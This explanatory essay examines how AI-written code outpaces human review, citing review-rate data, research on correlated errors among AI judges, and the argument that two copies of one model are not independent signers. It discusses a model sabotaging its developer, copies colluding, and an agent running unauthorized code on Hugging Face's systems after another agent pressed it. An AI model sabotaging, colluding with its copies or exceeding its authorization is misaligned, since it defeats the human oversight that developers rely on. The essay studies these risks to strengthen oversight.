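In most encounters between an AI and a reviewer, the AI proposes a change to a program and a person decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read those lines. If the time spent on review had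 stayed the same, each line would have received an eighth as much review time as in 2024.

An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

This is a real benefit, because people had missed all of those bugs. But the estimate covers accidental bugs, which nobody had tried to hide. Anthropic also describes them as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result does not show how well Claude catches mistakes made by Claude.

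Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company where this had already happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each of them merged. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

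The total number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
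| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Based on the percentages in the table, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers had not simply given up, but they could not keep pace with the growth.

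A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it, and reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Changes labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to merge once review began. Late in the study, however, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than a new feature. These measures mainly catch mistakes that soon cause visible trouble. A hidden backdoor would not show up in them until somebody found it, as the xz case shows. The evidence also comes from a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI,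 so it cannot establish what happens elsewhere. But reviewers should face similar pressure wherever the amount of code grows faster than the number of staff who can judge it.

A misaligned AI would benefit from this shift even if it persuaded nobody. If a third of all changes reach the product without human review, some of the AI's changes may never go to a human second signer.

### Why two copies are not two signers

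AI reviews are cheap, so a company that lacks human reviewers could ask for two or ten AI reviews of every change. The extra reviews help less if the AI reviewers make the same mistakes.

Researchers have studied this with AI judges, which are models that grade text or choose the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten of them and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. That sounds low, but it adds up. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

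n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and ρ = 0.21, this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the researchers' result. Adding judges soon helps very little, because the value can't exceed 1/ρ. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes, two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.21 between their misses, they would both miss about 7%. If they always missed the same changes, they would both miss 20%, and the second review would catch nothing that the first had missed.

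Buying the second AI reviewer from another company adds less protection than one might hope. Research from 2025, including *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different providers tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. Some of this overlap may come from the human graders who supplied the correct answers, since they sometimes disagreed with each other.

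*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate how far the models share faults. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none reasoned badly. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. The correlation of 0.21 is therefore a better guide to reviewing, though it will vary with the task.

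Human reviewers seem to overlap less than AI reviewers in the criticisms they make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, reports that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Reviewers who make the same criticism may both be right, so these figures don't measure how often they share errors. Still, the figures suggest that a human paired with an AI will notice a wider range of problems than two AIs.

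These studies compared different models. It is fairly safe to infer that two copies of one model are more alike still, because they share the same weights and therefore the same training, gaps in knowledge and habits. Their answers still vary by chance and with their instructions, so a copy told to look for flaws can find some that another copy introduced. A second copy is therefore useful for catching random slips, but much less useful for catching errors that come from the model itself.

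Shared goals are a more serious problem than shared errors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has left a model willing to sabotage its developer. The chance that two copies of the model are both willing is also close to 1%, because whatever went wrong in training went wrong in both (ρ is close to 1 in the earlier formula for partners who are alike). For two independent human colleagues, each with a 1% chance of being a defector, the chance that both are is only 0.01%. Choosing the reviewer at random protects well against human defectors, but it does not help if every reviewer in the pool is a copy of the same model.

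The copies would also have little difficulty finding each other. A human defector who approaches a colleague risks being reported, but a copy can expect another copy to have the same goals. The Hugging Face intrusion is a mild example of one agent giving way to another, though not necessarily to a copy of itself. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after noting in its reasoning that this would be unauthorized. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange to show how agents that do not distrust each other's goals can be manipulated.

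A company that counts an AI's approval as one of two signatures should therefore require the other to come from a person, at least for changes that could do lasting harm. The person should record a judgment before seeing the AI's. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find out which mistakes AI judges share. A company could do the same with the planted tests described earlier, by counting how many flawed changes get past both the human and the AI. If each misses 20% of the flawed changes and both miss the same 15%, the second signature adds very little.
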